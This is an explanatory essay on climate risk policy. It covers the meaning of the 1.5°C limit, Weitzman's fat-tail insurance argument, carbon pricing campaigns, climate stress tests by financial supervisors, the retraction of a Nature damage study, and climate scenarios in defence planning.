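*1.5 Degrees Was Never the End of the World* points out that 1.5°C marks no known planetary threshold and began as a moral statement. Some parts of the climate system may have real thresholds, but nobody knows that any of them lies exactly at 1.5°C or 2°C. Damage increases with warming both below and above 1.5°C, so preventing a rise from 1.6°C to 1.7°C remains worthwhile after the world has missed the 1.5°C limit. People who treat the limit as a real threshold may instead think that 1.4°C is safe and that at 1.6°C it is too late to act.

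David Victor and Charles Kennel argued in *Ditch the 2°C warming goal* (2014) that the goal was practically unachievable and let politicians pretend to be acting. They also thought average surface temperature was a poor measure, because it had hardly risen since 1998 while the oceans kept warming. They wanted governments to track several "vital signs" instead, including the heat stored in the oceans.

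In *Final report of the structured expert dialogue on the 2013−2015 review*, the dialogue's co-facilitators, Fischlin and Zou (2015), cited Victor and Kennel but concluded the opposite, that a temperature limit "serves its purpose well". Experts in the dialogue had advised judging temperature over several decades, and Fischlin and Zou thought that extra limits for sea level or ocean acidity would only reinforce the case for rapid cuts. Temperatures over the following decade supported their view that temperature was a suitable measure, although Victor and Kennel's doubts about whether the limit could be met have held up better.

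Jaeger and Jaeger offer the best defence of a simple number. They argue that a round number gives thousands of governments, companies and campaigners something common to plan around, even if scientists disagree about the ideal value. Game theorists call this a focal point. If strangers have to meet in Paris without arranging a place, many will go to the Eiffel Tower, because each expects the others to think of it. Cities likewise set a speed limit of 50 km/h rather than 47, although the danger doesn't jump at 50. Jaeger and Jaeger thought 2°C would serve better than 1.5°C, but the island states managed to shift attention to the lower number.

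### After the first year above 1.5°C

According to the World Meteorological Organization, the global average temperature in 2024 was about 1.55°C above the 1850–1900 level, making it the first calendar year above 1.5°C. One year doesn't breach the Paris limit, because scientists judge long-term warming over about two decades. Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt, notes that the agreement doesn't define its pre-industrial baseline, though the IPCC uses 1850–1900.

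The 1.5°C limit gained legal weight just as it was becoming harder to meet. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on countries' climate obligations, requested by the UN General Assembly after a campaign led by Vanuatu. The judges treated 1.5°C as the Paris Agreement's primary temperature goal, although the treaty mentions 2°C first, because governments had committed themselves to the lower number in later decisions. They also found that governments have limited discretion over their pledges, which must together be capable of meeting the goal. The judges called climate change an "urgent and existential threat", but they based the 1.5°C goal on what governments had agreed, not on the odds of catastrophe. The opinion isn't binding, though national courts can cite it.

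Later that year, the UN Environment Programme estimated that long-term warming would very likely pass 1.5°C within a decade. Governments therefore increasingly discuss overshoot, which means exceeding the limit and later bringing the temperature back down. Jaeger and Jaeger argued in 2010 that exceeding a limit is no reason to abandon it, just as speeding is no argument against speed limits. But reversing warming is much harder than slowing a car. At the IPCC's central estimate, lowering the temperature by 0.1°C means removing about 220 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, more than five years of current emissions.

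Carl-Friedrich Schleussner and colleagues warned in *Overconfidence in climate overshoot* (2024) that the climate may respond to emissions more strongly than the central estimate. The world might then need to remove several hundred billion tonnes of carbon dioxide just to reverse the extra warming. Even if temperatures returned to 1.5°C, the sea would continue to rise for centuries, and species lost in the meantime would not come back.

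## Did the insurance argument win converts and carbon prices?

A temperature limit doesn't specify how a government should cut emissions. Most economists recommend a carbon price, a tax or tradable permit that makes polluters pay for each tonne they emit. In the United States, some supporters of a carbon price used a simpler form of the tail argument. They argued that households pay for fire insurance although most houses never burn down, so a country should pay something to avoid ruinous warming.

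### From theorem to insurance policy

Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, restated his case for economists outside the field. He wrote that he cared far more about the basic ideas than about the mathematics he had wrapped them in. He compared a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed curve for climate sensitivity, both with a 50% chance of exceeding 3°C and a 15% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. The table gives the resulting odds of eventual warming at three levels of greenhouse gases, in parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide equivalent:

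| Level | Median warming | Over 5°C, fat tail | Over 5°C, thin tail | Over 10°C, fat tail | Over 10°C, thin tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ppm | 2.5°C | 6.5% | 2% | 0.83% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 600 ppm | 3.3°C | 15% | 14% | 1.9% | 0.001% |
| 700 ppm | 4.0°C | 25% | 29% | 3.2% | 0.1% |

Weitzman took this as indirect evidence that the main purpose of limiting greenhouse gases is to insure against catastrophe. With the fat tail, stopping at 500 ppm instead of 700 lowers median warming by just over a third but cuts the chance of exceeding 5°C by about three-quarters. The thin tail gives an even larger cut, from 29% to 2%. So the case for insurance depends on a fat tail only for warming of 10°C, not 5°C.

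He also conceded that a fat tail of temperatures isn't enough by itself. In the standard model, 10°C of warming two centuries from now would leave people 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times, and few people would pay much to insure against that.

### The 10% in *Climate Shock*

Weitzman then wrote a popular book, *Climate Shock*, with Gernot Wagner, an economist at the Environmental Defense Fund. Wagner and Weitzman (2015) put the chance of eventual warming above 6°C at about 10%. In its summary, the publisher compares this to a 10% chance of a fatal car accident and asks why people insure their lives but not their planet. The comparison leaves out timing, since the warming would take decades or centuries to arrive.

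According to the book's notes, Wagner and Weitzman based the number on greenhouse gases reaching 700 ppm, as in an International Energy Agency scenario in which governments kept their existing promises. For climate sensitivity, they started from the IPCC's 2013 judgment that it was "likely" between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. Since the IPCC had not written "very likely", they gave that range a 78% probability, midway between the 66% and 90% thresholds for the two terms, and split the other 22% equally between values below and above it. They then fitted a log-normal curve, which rules out values below zero and has a long upper tail. By the book's definition, that tail is "heavy", which is between thin and fat.

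At 700 ppm, eventual warming is about 1.32 times climate sensitivity, so 6°C requires a sensitivity just above 4.5°C. The 10% chance of exceeding 6°C is therefore close to the 11% chance that Wagner and Weitzman had assigned to a sensitivity above 4.5°C by taking a midpoint. When they instead assumed a 70% chance that sensitivity was within the IPCC's range, the chance of exceeding 6°C rose to nearly 15%.

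The IPCC narrowed its range in 2021, but this changes the 10% less than one might expect. The last column below uses the same kind of curve, refitted to give a 5% chance of a sensitivity below 2°C and a 5% chance of one above 5°C:

| Level | Chance of over 6°C, *Climate Shock* | With the IPCC's 2021 range |
|---|---|---|
| 500 ppm | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 600 ppm | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| 700 ppm | 10.6% | 9.7% |
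| 800 ppm | 17.3% | 21% |

Very high and very low climate sensitivities both became less likely, and at 700 ppm the two changes nearly cancel out. When scientists first narrowed the range, Energy Bulletin drew attention to the rise in its lower bound: "It looks like we aren't going to get lucky." If "very likely" means 95% instead of 90%, the figure for 700 ppm falls to about 6%.

The assumption about emissions matters more. Lowering the concentration from 700 to 600 ppm removes about three-quarters of the risk in the last column. The International Energy Agency expected its 700 ppm scenario to bring 3.6°C of long-run warming. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated about 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies. The two figures cover different periods, but the outlook has clearly improved, and the 10% figure now applies to a pessimistic path.

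### Is cutting emissions like buying insurance?

Cutting emissions is more like rewiring a house to prevent a fire than buying fire insurance, because it lowers the chance of a loss but pays nobody if the loss happens anyway.

The difference affects how much a cautious person should spend. Suppose someone has $100 and a 10% chance of losing $90. Insurance at a fair price costs $9 and leaves her with $91 whatever happens, so anyone averse to risk would buy it. Now suppose she can't buy insurance but can spend $5 on prevention that halves the chance of loss. If the loss happens anyway, she has $5 left instead of $10. With the marginal utility used earlier, C^-2, that exactly offsets the lower chance of loss, and she is also $5 poorer if nothing goes wrong. She should refuse, although someone with a milder aversion to risk should accept. The economists Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt showed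 in 1985 that people who are more averse to risk always want more insurance but don't always want more prevention.

This problem is smaller for the climate, because cutting emissions also makes the damage less severe, and most of the people who pay won't suffer the worst of it. But the problem still means that "people insure their homes" isn't a sufficient reason to cut emissions.

Robert Litterman, a former head of risk management at Goldman Sachs, identified another condition. Insurance is valuable because it pays out when people are poor, so cutting emissions works as insurance only if the worst climate damage would come when people are poor. In *Robert Litterman interview* (Clement 2019), he explained that Nordhaus had assumed damage would be worst when people are rich, since fast economic growth brings both more wealth and more pollution. If the value of an extra dollar falls with the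 square of consumption (C^-2), avoiding $100 of damage is worth only $25 when people are twice as rich as today, but $400 when they are half as rich. Litterman thought the worst damage would come when people are poor, because a catastrophe could itself make them poor.

The other difficulty is setting the premium, because insurers price fire cover from records of many thousands of fires, and no such records exist for a ruined climate. Litterman supported a carbon price of about $120 a tonne, or a little over $1 on a gallon of petrol. He wanted it immediately, and compared the situation to that of a driver who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead in the fog and should slam on the brakes. Wagner and Weitzman, in *New Climate-Economic Thinking*, treated the US government's figure of about $40 as a minimum and argued that some concentrations of greenhouse gases should not be exceeded. All three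 accepted the comparison with insurance, but it did not determine how high any of them thought the premium should be.

### Jerry Taylor and the Republicans

Jerry Taylor is the best-known convert. He spent 23 years at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, where he argued that warming would be modest and that preventing it would cost too much. He left in 2014 and founded the Niskanen Center to promote a carbon tax to Republicans.

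Taylor told Skibell (2017), in *Ex-skeptic on the libertarian case for climate action*, that Weitzman's fat-tails argument "blows up the case for non-action" and that the economists he relied on had more or less surrendered. He overstated this, since Nordhaus and Pindyck had both published objections. Litterman later visited him at Cato and argued that he should consider the full range of outcomes instead of defending a guess about the most likely one. Taylor said that when Litterman left, "my position was in shambles".

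But Taylor had begun to doubt his position before he heard either argument. In On the Media's *How to Turn Climate Change Skeptics Into Advocates*, he describes claiming on television that the climate scientist James Hansen had greatly exaggerated future warming. His opponent, Joe Romm, challenged him afterwards to reread Hansen's 1988 testimony. Taylor found that Hansen had overestimated emissions, not the climate's response to them, and that the scientists who had supplied the criticism seemed to know this. He also credits an article by the legal scholar Jonathan Adler, who argued that libertarians don't normally let one person destroy another's property just because the first gains more than the second loses. The insurance argument came last and completed his conversion.

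In *What Changed My Mind About Climate Change?*, Taylor (2019) gave a more orderly version in which risk management came first. He compared cutting emissions to holding bonds, which investors hold even though shares will probably earn more. He also tried to reassure conservatives that this differed from the precautionary principle, because a risk manager counts the chance of good surprises as well as bad ones. MasterResource, a free-market energy blog, called his conversion fake.

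At first Taylor tried to persuade members of Congress without arguing about climate science, telling them that regulation was coming anyway and that a tax would suit them better. This failed, he told On the Media, because Republicans who did not see climate change as a significant risk had little motive to act. Presenting it as "a risk just like any other" was better received than claims of certain doom, but the insurance argument appeals only to people who already think the risk might be real.

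Taylor estimated that 40 to 50 Republicans in the House and 10 to 12 in the Senate privately wanted a way out of their party's position, but feared losing a primary. In July 2018, the House voted 229 to 180 for a resolution condemning a carbon tax as harmful to the economy, and six Republicans voted against it. Either Taylor's sympathisers were too afraid to oppose the resolution, or there were fewer of them than he thought.

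### Business leaders and elder statesmen

The Risky Business project presented climate change to American companies in the language of risk management. Michael Bloomberg, the investor Tom Steyer and Henry Paulson, a former Treasury secretary and head of Goldman Sachs, launched it in 2013. Its 2014 report estimated that $238 billion to $507 billion of existing coastal property would probably be below sea level by 2100, with a 1-in-20 chance of more than $701 billion. These tail estimates were much less extreme than Weitzman's, and a property investor could use them. The report recommended no particular policy, though Paulson separately called for a carbon tax.

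In February 2017 Paulson joined two former secretaries of state, James Baker and George Shultz, in proposing a carbon tax of $40 a tonne. The government would return the money to households in equal shares, about $2,000 in the first year for a family of four, and scrap many climate regulations. They acknowledged that people could question how much of the warming was man-made, but argued that the risks were too big to leave unhedged and the country needed an insurance policy. Shultz often said that Ronald Reagan had supported the Montreal Protocol for the same reason.

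Litterman joined the board of the Climate Leadership Council, which promoted the plan. In 2019 he told Clement that its supporters ranged from ExxonMobil to the World Wildlife Fund and asked, "How many people are not in that coalition?" Two years later Greenpeace released a secret recording of an ExxonMobil lobbyist saying that a carbon tax was not going to happen and that the idea gave the company a talking point. ExxonMobil disowned his remarks, and the council suspended the company's membership.

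### What other free-market writers made of it

*Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe*, by Ronald Bailey, science correspondent for the libertarian magazine Reason, rejects Weitzman's argument. Bailey repeats Nordhaus's calculation that the dismal theorem implies the world should spend $10 trillion to avoid a one-in-100-billion chance of an asteroid strike, when it was spending perhaps $4 million a year on tracking asteroids. He also quotes Nordhaus's list of other possible catastrophes, which includes runaway computer systems and enslavement by advanced robots. Taken literally, the theorem would justify unlimited spending on insurance against each of them.

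Bailey preferred to learn more before acting. Nordhaus had run his model with a climate sensitivity of 10°C and damage that rose steeply from 3°C of warming, and still found that humanity had 80 years to eliminate emissions. That is reassuring only if governments would use those years to do it. Bailey ended by asking why nobody had estimated the fat tail of catastrophes caused by bad government policy. The question is fair, because climate policy can also do damage. Taylor, drawing on the economist Richard Tol, partly answers it by arguing that governments can cancel a wasteful green energy scheme fairly easily, while carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries and is very expensive to remove.

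The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, was more receptive. Its *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty is Vital to Improve Climate Literacy* recommends explaining improbable disasters by comparison with car and home insurance, and accepts that these "tail events matter most". It leaves policymakers to work out the appropriate premium.

### Carbon prices in practice

The United States still has no federal carbon price. A cap-and-trade bill passed the House in 2009 but never passed the Senate. In 2017 Taylor hoped that Republicans would need a carbon tax to pay for their tax cuts. He thought the tax could raise $2 trillion in ten years, but Republicans borrowed to pay for the cuts instead. Congress never adopted the Baker–Shultz plan.

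Voters in Washington State rejected a carbon price twice. The 2016 proposal would have started at $15 a tonne and returned the money mainly through a lower sales tax. It lost by 59% to 41%, after several environmental groups declined to support it because they wanted to spend the revenue on clean energy and poorer communities. Yoram Bauman, who founded the campaign, had co-written the 2013 paper arguing that the fat tail should have little influence on standard analyses, so at least one leading advocate of a carbon tax didn't need the fat tail to justify the tax. The 2018 proposal would have spent the money much as those groups wanted. It lost by 57% to 43%, after oil companies paid for most of a campaign against it that cost about $31 million.

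These votes are weak evidence about the insurance argument, because both disputes were largely about who would pay and who would get the money. Washington's legislature passed a cap-and-trade law in 2021 without a referendum. By 2024, the law was funding transport and clean-air projects that its defenders could cite, and 62% of voters chose to keep it.

Carbon pricing has spread much further abroad. In 2025 the World Bank counted 80 carbon taxes and trading systems, which covered about 28% of global emissions. Canada abolished its consumer carbon charge that year but kept the one for industry. In January 2026 the European Union began applying a carbon charge to imports such as steel and cement.

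The insurance argument does not seem to have been the main reason for the largest or earliest carbon prices. Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990 and Sweden followed in 1991 as part of a general tax reform, long before Weitzman wrote about fat tails. The European Union started its trading system in 2005 to meet its Kyoto Protocol target cheaply. British Columbia announced its tax in February 2008, a year before Weitzman's dismal theorem appeared in print, and promised to return the revenue through other tax cuts. Legislators may have had catastrophe in mind, but the governments could justify these policies without it. More recently, the European Union's import charge has given exporting countries a different motive to price carbon, because their companies pay less at the border if they have already paid a carbon price at home.

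## Why did financial supervisors, reinsurers and defence planners adopt worst-case thinking?

Members of Congress could ignore the insurance argument, but some institutions exist to prepare for bad outcomes. Insurance supervisors must make sure insurers can pay claims after a terrible year, and defence ministries prepare for wars that will probably never happen. Both had methods for dealing with extremes long before anyone applied those methods to the climate.

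### The one-in-200-year rule

The central requirement of Solvency II, the rules that European insurers follow, is that an insurer hold enough capital to cover its losses over the next year with 99.5% confidence (*Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, EIOPA, the European Union's insurance supervisor). Skadden's *The Standard Formula* (2024) explains that the insurer should survive all losses except those so extreme that they occur less than once in 200 years.

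If an insurer simulates the coming year 10,000 times and loses more than £300 million in 50 of the runs, or 0.5%, it has to hold £300 million. This standard is much stricter than the 67% chance of success that governments often accept for the 2°C limit. But like the 95th-percentile carbon value in the United States, the amount does not depend on how large the losses are in those 50 worst runs. Swiss supervisors partly avoid this problem by using the average loss in the worst 1% of cases.

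Insurers can make such calculations because they have long records of storms and floods and their contracts usually cap what they pay. A company also can't lose more than it owns, so it doesn't face the unlimited losses in Weitzman's theorem.

The rule covers only one year at a time. An insurer that exactly met the standard every year for 30 years would have a 14% chance of at least one loss beyond its required capital. At the recent trend of about 0.2°C a decade, the climate warms by only about 0.02°C in a year. So the rule makes insurers hold capital against the storms that today's climate can produce, but not against those that the climate of 2060 could produce.

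Reinsurers, which insure insurers against their largest losses, noticed the climate problem early. Munich Re, one of the two biggest, discussed warming from carbon dioxide in a 1973 booklet on floods and soon hired scientists to study natural hazards. It needed to know whether past disasters were still a good guide to future claims.

A reinsurer that expects more disasters can charge more or offer less cover. Reinsurers raised their prices sharply in January 2023, after Hurricane Ian and several years of expensive disasters. By January 2026 prices had fallen again because investors had put more money into the business, even though the planet had not cooled. Reinsurance prices are therefore a poor measure of how worried the industry is about the long run.

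Some reinsurers also restricted what they would insure. Munich Re stopped covering most new coal plants in rich countries in 2018 and new oil and gas fields in 2023. A joint commitment proved less durable. In 2021 several large companies founded the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance, whose members promised to bring the emissions associated with their insurance policies to net zero by 2050. Munich Re left in March 2023, citing the risk of antitrust lawsuits. Swiss Re, AXA and Allianz followed within two months, and the alliance closed in 2024.

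### From insurers to central banks

Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, presented the insurers' approach as a model for the rest of finance in *Breaking the tragedy of the horizon*, a 2015 speech at Lloyd's, the London insurance market (Carney, 2015). He praised insurers for recognising that today's rare catastrophes could become normal. He pointed out that British insurers had come through 2011, one of the worst years on record for claims, because they held capital for a one-in-200-year loss. He also cited a Lloyd's estimate that 20 cm of sea-level rise at the tip of Manhattan had increased insured losses in New York from Superstorm Sandy by 30%.

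Carney used the phrase "tragedy of the horizon" to mean that the worst effects of climate change would come too late for the people now in charge to worry about. Central bankers set interest rates with the next two years in mind, and even those responsible for financial stability seldom plan more than a decade ahead.

He described three ways climate change could threaten the financial system. Floods and storms could destroy property, victims could sue the companies they held responsible, and a sudden move away from fossil fuels could make many investments worthless. By the IPCC's estimates, keeping warming to 2°C would mean leaving between two-thirds and four-fifths of the world's proven fossil fuel reserves unburned. The bad case for a bank might therefore be a strong climate policy introduced without warning. A supervisor could take this risk seriously without having a view on whether warming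 could reach 6°C.

Carney thought it would be a mistake to speed up green investment by changing how much capital banks and insurers must hold, because those rules exist to keep firms solvent. He preferred that companies publish their emissions and their plans for a 2°C world, so that investors could judge the risk. An industry task force wrote voluntary recommendations for this in 2017. By 2019, its supporters included three-quarters of the most important global banks and eight of the ten largest asset managers, according to a speech by Carney published by the Bank for International Settlements.

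A group of central banks and supervisors founded the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS) in December 2017. It now has 147 members and publishes climate scenarios that banks and supervisors around the world use.

Central bankers came closest to Weitzman's argument in *The Green Swan*, which Patrick Bolton and colleagues wrote for the BIS and the Bank of France in 2020. The title adapts Nassim Taleb's "black swan", a rare and unforeseen event with enormous effects. Bolton and colleagues argued that climate disasters differ from ordinary black swans because some of them are almost certain to happen, though nobody knows which or when. They also thought that such disasters could threaten humanity, and that past data could not show how likely they were. They warned that central banks might become "climate rescuers of last resort", buying ruined assets in a crisis whose cause they could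 not remove. They recommended that governments act and that central banks use scenarios in the meantime.

### The Bank of England's stress test

In a stress test, supervisors describe a bad future and ask banks what they would lose in it. The Bank of England ran one on climate change with the largest British banks and insurers in 2021 and 2022, and described it in *Results of the 2021 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES)* (2022). Each of the test's three scenarios covered 30 years. To keep the results simple, the Bank told participants to assume that they would keep the loans and investments they held at the end of 2020 throughout.

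| | Early Action | Late Action | No Additional Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate policy | Tightens gradually from the start | Delayed for ten years, then sudden | No new measures |
| Warming by the end of the scenario | 1.8°C | 1.8°C | 3.3°C |
| Extra loan losses for banks | About £85 billion | About £110 billion | About £50 billion |

The Bank published the £110 billion figure, and the amounts for the other two scenarios are rough estimates based on its percentages. On these figures, 3.3°C of warming would cost banks about half as much as a badly timed move to clean energy.

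The warming in this scenario was extreme. Even with very high emissions, the IPCC's 2021 range for the middle of the century reaches only about 3°C. The Bank had deliberately brought forward conditions that would occur much later. But it counted only 30 years of damage, although most of the harm would come afterwards, and it left out migration and conflict. The Bank also found that banks were less able to assess physical damage than the effects of climate policy.

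Insurers reported the opposite pattern. No Additional Action was the worst of the three scenarios for them, and in it life insurers' investments lost just over 15% of their value. British general insurers, which cover homes and businesses, expected their average yearly losses to rise by about 50%, although the Bank's staff thought the increase could be up to four times as large. Some estimates were little more than guesses. When several participants assessed the same corporate customers, the most cautious predicted losses about ten times higher than the least cautious.

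The Bank concluded that firms could bear the costs of a transition to net zero without much damage to their capital. On average, losses reduced annual profits by 10% to 15%. Customers might do worse. In the hottest scenario, about 7% of the households these insurers covered could lose their insurance, because their homes had become uninsurable or the price was too high. They might then struggle to get a new mortgage.

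The Bank used the results to give each firm feedback and to inform later guidance. It said the exercise "will not be used to set capital requirements".

### The actuaries' criticism

Actuaries calculate risks for insurers and pension funds, so official scenarios that leave out the worst cases should concern them. *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios* (Trust, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) argued that the scenarios in common use left those cases out. The report, written for the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA), the British professional body, with the University of Exeter, found that the economic models behind these scenarios largely ignored tipping points, sea-level rise and mass migration. Sandy Trust, the lead author, compared this to modelling the Titanic hitting an iceberg but excluding the possibility that the ship could sink (IFoA, *Climate scenario models in financial services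 significantly underestimate climate risk*, 2023).

Trust and colleagues collected examples from the published reports of large British investors. One investor expected to lose 0.2% a year from either an orderly or a disorderly transition, but only 0.1% a year if the world warmed by 3°C or more. The investors in the sample warned that such results probably understated the physical danger. But Julius Pursaill, an investment adviser, wrote in his endorsement of the report that few pension trustees had significantly changed their investments as a result of these exercises.

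Trust and colleagues pointed out that official climate scenarios are not the one-in-200 cases that insurers know from capital rules. But nobody could say what a one-in-200 climate loss would be, because estimates of the damage differ so much. Some economists put the loss from 3°C of warming at about 2% of world output, while the consultancy Cambridge Econometrics put the loss from 4°C at 65%.

Trust and colleagues suggested that firms instead choose a "ruin temperature", at which the economy loses everything, and work backwards to the damage at lower temperatures. This keeps the worst case in the calculation, but the answer depends on the temperature chosen. If damage rises with the square of warming, 3°C of warming costs a quarter of output when the ruin temperature is 6°C, but 9% when it is 10°C. The ruin temperature has the same role as Weitzman's floor on consumption, and no one has data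 on either.

The actuaries' later reports went further. In 2024 they asked policymakers to consider the risk of "climate ruin", and the IFoA's *Actuaries call for policymakers to consider risk of climate ruin* (2024) quotes a warning that climate change could do more damage than the World Wars. An actuary in the British civil service helped write a further report on "Planetary Solvency", according to the Government Actuary's Department's *Actuaries highlight the increasing risk of Planetary Insolvency*. The report proposed managing the planet the way a supervisor manages a large bank, with agreed limits on risk and a recovery plan for when the world exceeds them.

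*Parasol Lost* (Trust, Bettis and colleagues, January 2026) compares climate policy to banking before the 2008 crisis, when bankers trusted models that left out the connections between firms. It rightly warns that planning for a central estimate is dangerous when the upper end is much worse. But an insurer can prepare for a one-in-200-year storm without claiming that the storm is likely, and the paper doesn't keep risks and forecasts clearly separate. It presents evidence that climate sensitivity might lie towards the top of the IPCC's range, then calls warming of more than 2°C before 2050 "likely" and "catastrophic".

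Climate scientists share the actuaries' complaint about economic models. Researchers at Exeter and the think tank Carbon Tracker consulted 68 of them and concluded that the models systematically underestimate damage, according to Common Dreams' *Scientists Warn 'Garbage' Models Underestimate Risk of Economic Collapse From Climate Crisis* (2026). These scientists know which physical climate effects the models omit, but they have no special expertise in how economies would cope.

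### The Kotz retraction

By then the NGFS had already raised its estimates of chronic damage, the kind that builds up gradually, by a factor of two to four (NGFS 2024). It based the new figures on a 2024 article in *Nature* by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), which estimated how past changes in temperature and rainfall affected incomes in different regions. The NGFS also calculated that an orderly path to net zero would need a carbon price of about $300 a tonne by 2035, some $50 more than in its previous scenarios, mainly because governments had delayed cutting emissions.

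In August 2025 *Nature* published two critiques of the study by Kotz and colleagues (summarised in Retraction Watch, 2025). In one, a group of economists noted that the study's projected 62% loss of world output by 2100 was roughly three times as large as in similar studies. The economic data for Uzbekistan contained errors, and removing the country brought the result close to those of earlier studies. In the other, Christof Schötz, a researcher at the same institute as Kotz, argued that neighbouring regions have much in common and so are not independent evidence. Once he corrected for this, the results were no longer statistically significant.

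Kotz and colleagues broadly accepted the criticism and retracted the article on 3 December 2025. They corrected their estimate of the income loss by mid-century from 19% to 17%, with a wider range of uncertainty. Schötz said they had still not solved the problem he raised. In *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), PIK maintains that the damage by mid-century exceeds the cost of cutting emissions, but acknowledges that the new analysis has not yet passed peer review.

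The NGFS left its scenarios in place and told users to bear the retraction in mind. *A huge retraction, the usual playbook and reason for optimism*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that the only proper response was to stop using the damage estimates. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* defends the field, arguing that the corrected figure is close to the original and that the institute's own estimates, from different data, are similar in size. This defence is reasonable for the mid-century estimate but less convincing for 2100, where data from one small country had roughly tripled the estimated loss.

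The retraction has little bearing on the risk of catastrophe, because the estimate left out tipping points and sea-level rise, as NGFS (2025) acknowledges. The network had tried to show the danger of severe warming by finding a larger central estimate, so a single error could discredit the whole exercise. A separate worst-case scenario, clearly not a forecast, would have been less vulnerable to such an error. The NGFS plans to publish new long-term scenarios at the end of 2026, with advice from an independent scientific committee.

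### Did capital rules change?

In Britain, supervisors changed what firms must study and report, but they have not added a capital requirement for climate change. In late 2025 the Bank of England updated its expectations of how firms should manage climate risks. Bank of England (2026) describes firms' progress as uneven and admits that current scenario tools still omit tipping points and wider social effects. Its staff estimate that if investors suddenly took climate risks into account, asset prices could move about as much as in recent episodes of market stress. Existing rules still raise an insurer's required capital if severe floods become more common, because its one-in-200-year loss grows.

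The European Central Bank (ECB) has gone somewhat further. Hürriyet Daily News' *ECB warns extreme water scarcity puts eurozone output at risk* reports that in 2026 the ECB added climate considerations to the terms on which it accepts companies' bonds as security for loans to banks. This can reduce how much banks may borrow against the bonds of companies that a rapid transition would hurt. In November 2025 the ECB also ordered ABANCA, a Spanish bank, to pay €187,650, a trivial sum for a bank of that size, for failing to assess on time which climate risks it faced. In 2024 EIOPA advised the European Commission to require extra capital for fossil fuel shares and bonds, but only the Commission could propose turning that advice into a rule.

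American supervisors abandoned most of their climate work in 2025. The Federal Reserve left the NGFS on 17 January, three days before President Trump's inauguration, saying that the network's work had spread beyond the Fed's legal mandate. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, left in February. In October, the three main federal banking regulators withdrew the principles on climate risk that they had issued for large banks two years earlier. They could do this quickly because the principles imposed no capital requirements. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, published a framework for disclosing climate risks in June 2025 but let each country decide whether to use it.

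### Climate change as a military problem

Defence planners often write scenarios, detailed accounts of how a crisis might unfold, and then check whether their forces, bases and supplies would cope. They can use a scenario without knowing how likely it is, as long as it could happen and would be dangerous. The IPCC later used storylines in a similar way.

In 2003 Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's office for long-range thinking, commissioned a climate scenario from the consultants Peter Schwartz and Doug Randall. In the scenario, the Atlantic currents that warm northern Europe weaken abruptly around 2010. Europe turns cold and dry, harvests fail, and countries fight over food and water. Schwartz and Randall called this extreme but plausible. In early 2004 some newspapers presented it as a secret Pentagon prediction. Marshall replied that much of it was speculation. The Bush administration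 did not change its climate policy, and there is little sign that the scenario affected military plans.

A more ordinary report, *National Security and the Threat of Climate Change*, achieved much more. Eleven retired generals and admirals published it in April 2007 with the CNA Corporation, a military research organisation. They called climate change a "threat multiplier" because it would worsen hunger, water shortages and weak government in places that were already unstable. Gordon Sullivan, a former army chief of staff, argued that commanders never have complete certainty and that waiting for it leads to disaster on the battlefield. Experiments on whether such language persuades the public have had mixed results, but the officers were mainly addressing the government.

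The officers recommended including climate change in national security strategy. Within a year, Congress passed a law requiring the Pentagon to consider climate change in its main planning documents, and the 2010 defence review did so. The timing and the similarity between the recommendation and the law make this one of the clearer cases of influence on official planning. The officers also wanted the United States to cut emissions to help stabilise the climate, but Congress did not act on that. The cap-and-trade bill failed in the Senate even though retired officers campaigned for it.

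The Pentagon spent money mostly on its own bases, and past damage was probably a better argument for that spending than any scenario. In a 2019 report to Congress, it found that 53 of 79 priority installations already faced recurrent flooding. After Hurricane Michael wrecked Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida in 2018, the air force rebuilt it to withstand stronger winds and higher seas.

In 2015 Sir David King, the British foreign secretary's climate envoy, led a risk assessment with experts from the United States, China and India. King and his colleagues applied the tail argument more directly than the American officers had. They advised that governments should ask what they most wanted to avoid and how its probability would change over time, instead of what was most likely to happen. They calculated that one metre of sea-level rise would make a once-a-century flood in New York about 200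 times as likely. They proposed that heads of government receive such assessments regularly.

The Foreign Office had commissioned the report, and British and Chinese experts later continued the work together. But the report had no visible effect on Britain's budget. Four months after it appeared, the Treasury cancelled a £1 billion competition to build plants that capture carbon dioxide. King has kept making the case and wrote the foreword to *Parasol Lost*.

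In January 2021 President Biden ordered the US intelligence agencies to assess the security effects of climate change. In their National Intelligence Estimate that October, the agencies judged that the risks to American interests would grow through 2040, and named eleven countries as especially vulnerable, among them Afghanistan, Haiti and Pakistan. The Pentagon then asked Congress for about $3.1 billion for climate work in 2023, or 0.4% of its budget request, largely to protect bases. In 2022 the army set a target to halve its net emissions by 2030. The estimate probably caused little of this, since Biden had ordered the Pentagon to plan for climate change in the same document that commissioned the estimate.

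Australia's Office of National Intelligence assessed climate risks for the government in 2022. The government has never published the result, despite appeals from retired defence leaders, so outsiders can't judge how much it influenced defence planning. The assessment can't have been the reason for the country's 2030 emissions target, because parliament legislated the target in September 2022, before the agency finished its work.

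Britain published a national security assessment of ecosystem collapse in January 2026, after delays and a freedom of information request. Officials examined ecosystems on which the world's food and climate depend, such as the Amazon and Congo rainforests and the coral reefs of South-East Asia. They judged that all of these were on a path to collapse and saw a "realistic possibility" that some would begin to collapse from 2030. In British intelligence reports, that phrase means a probability of roughly 40% to 50%. The assessment came with no new money, and the government had already announced that it would cut foreign aid, which helps to protect forests abroad, to spend more on defence. Iceland had responded to a similar warning in 2025 by classing a possible collapse of the Atlantic currents as a national security risk.

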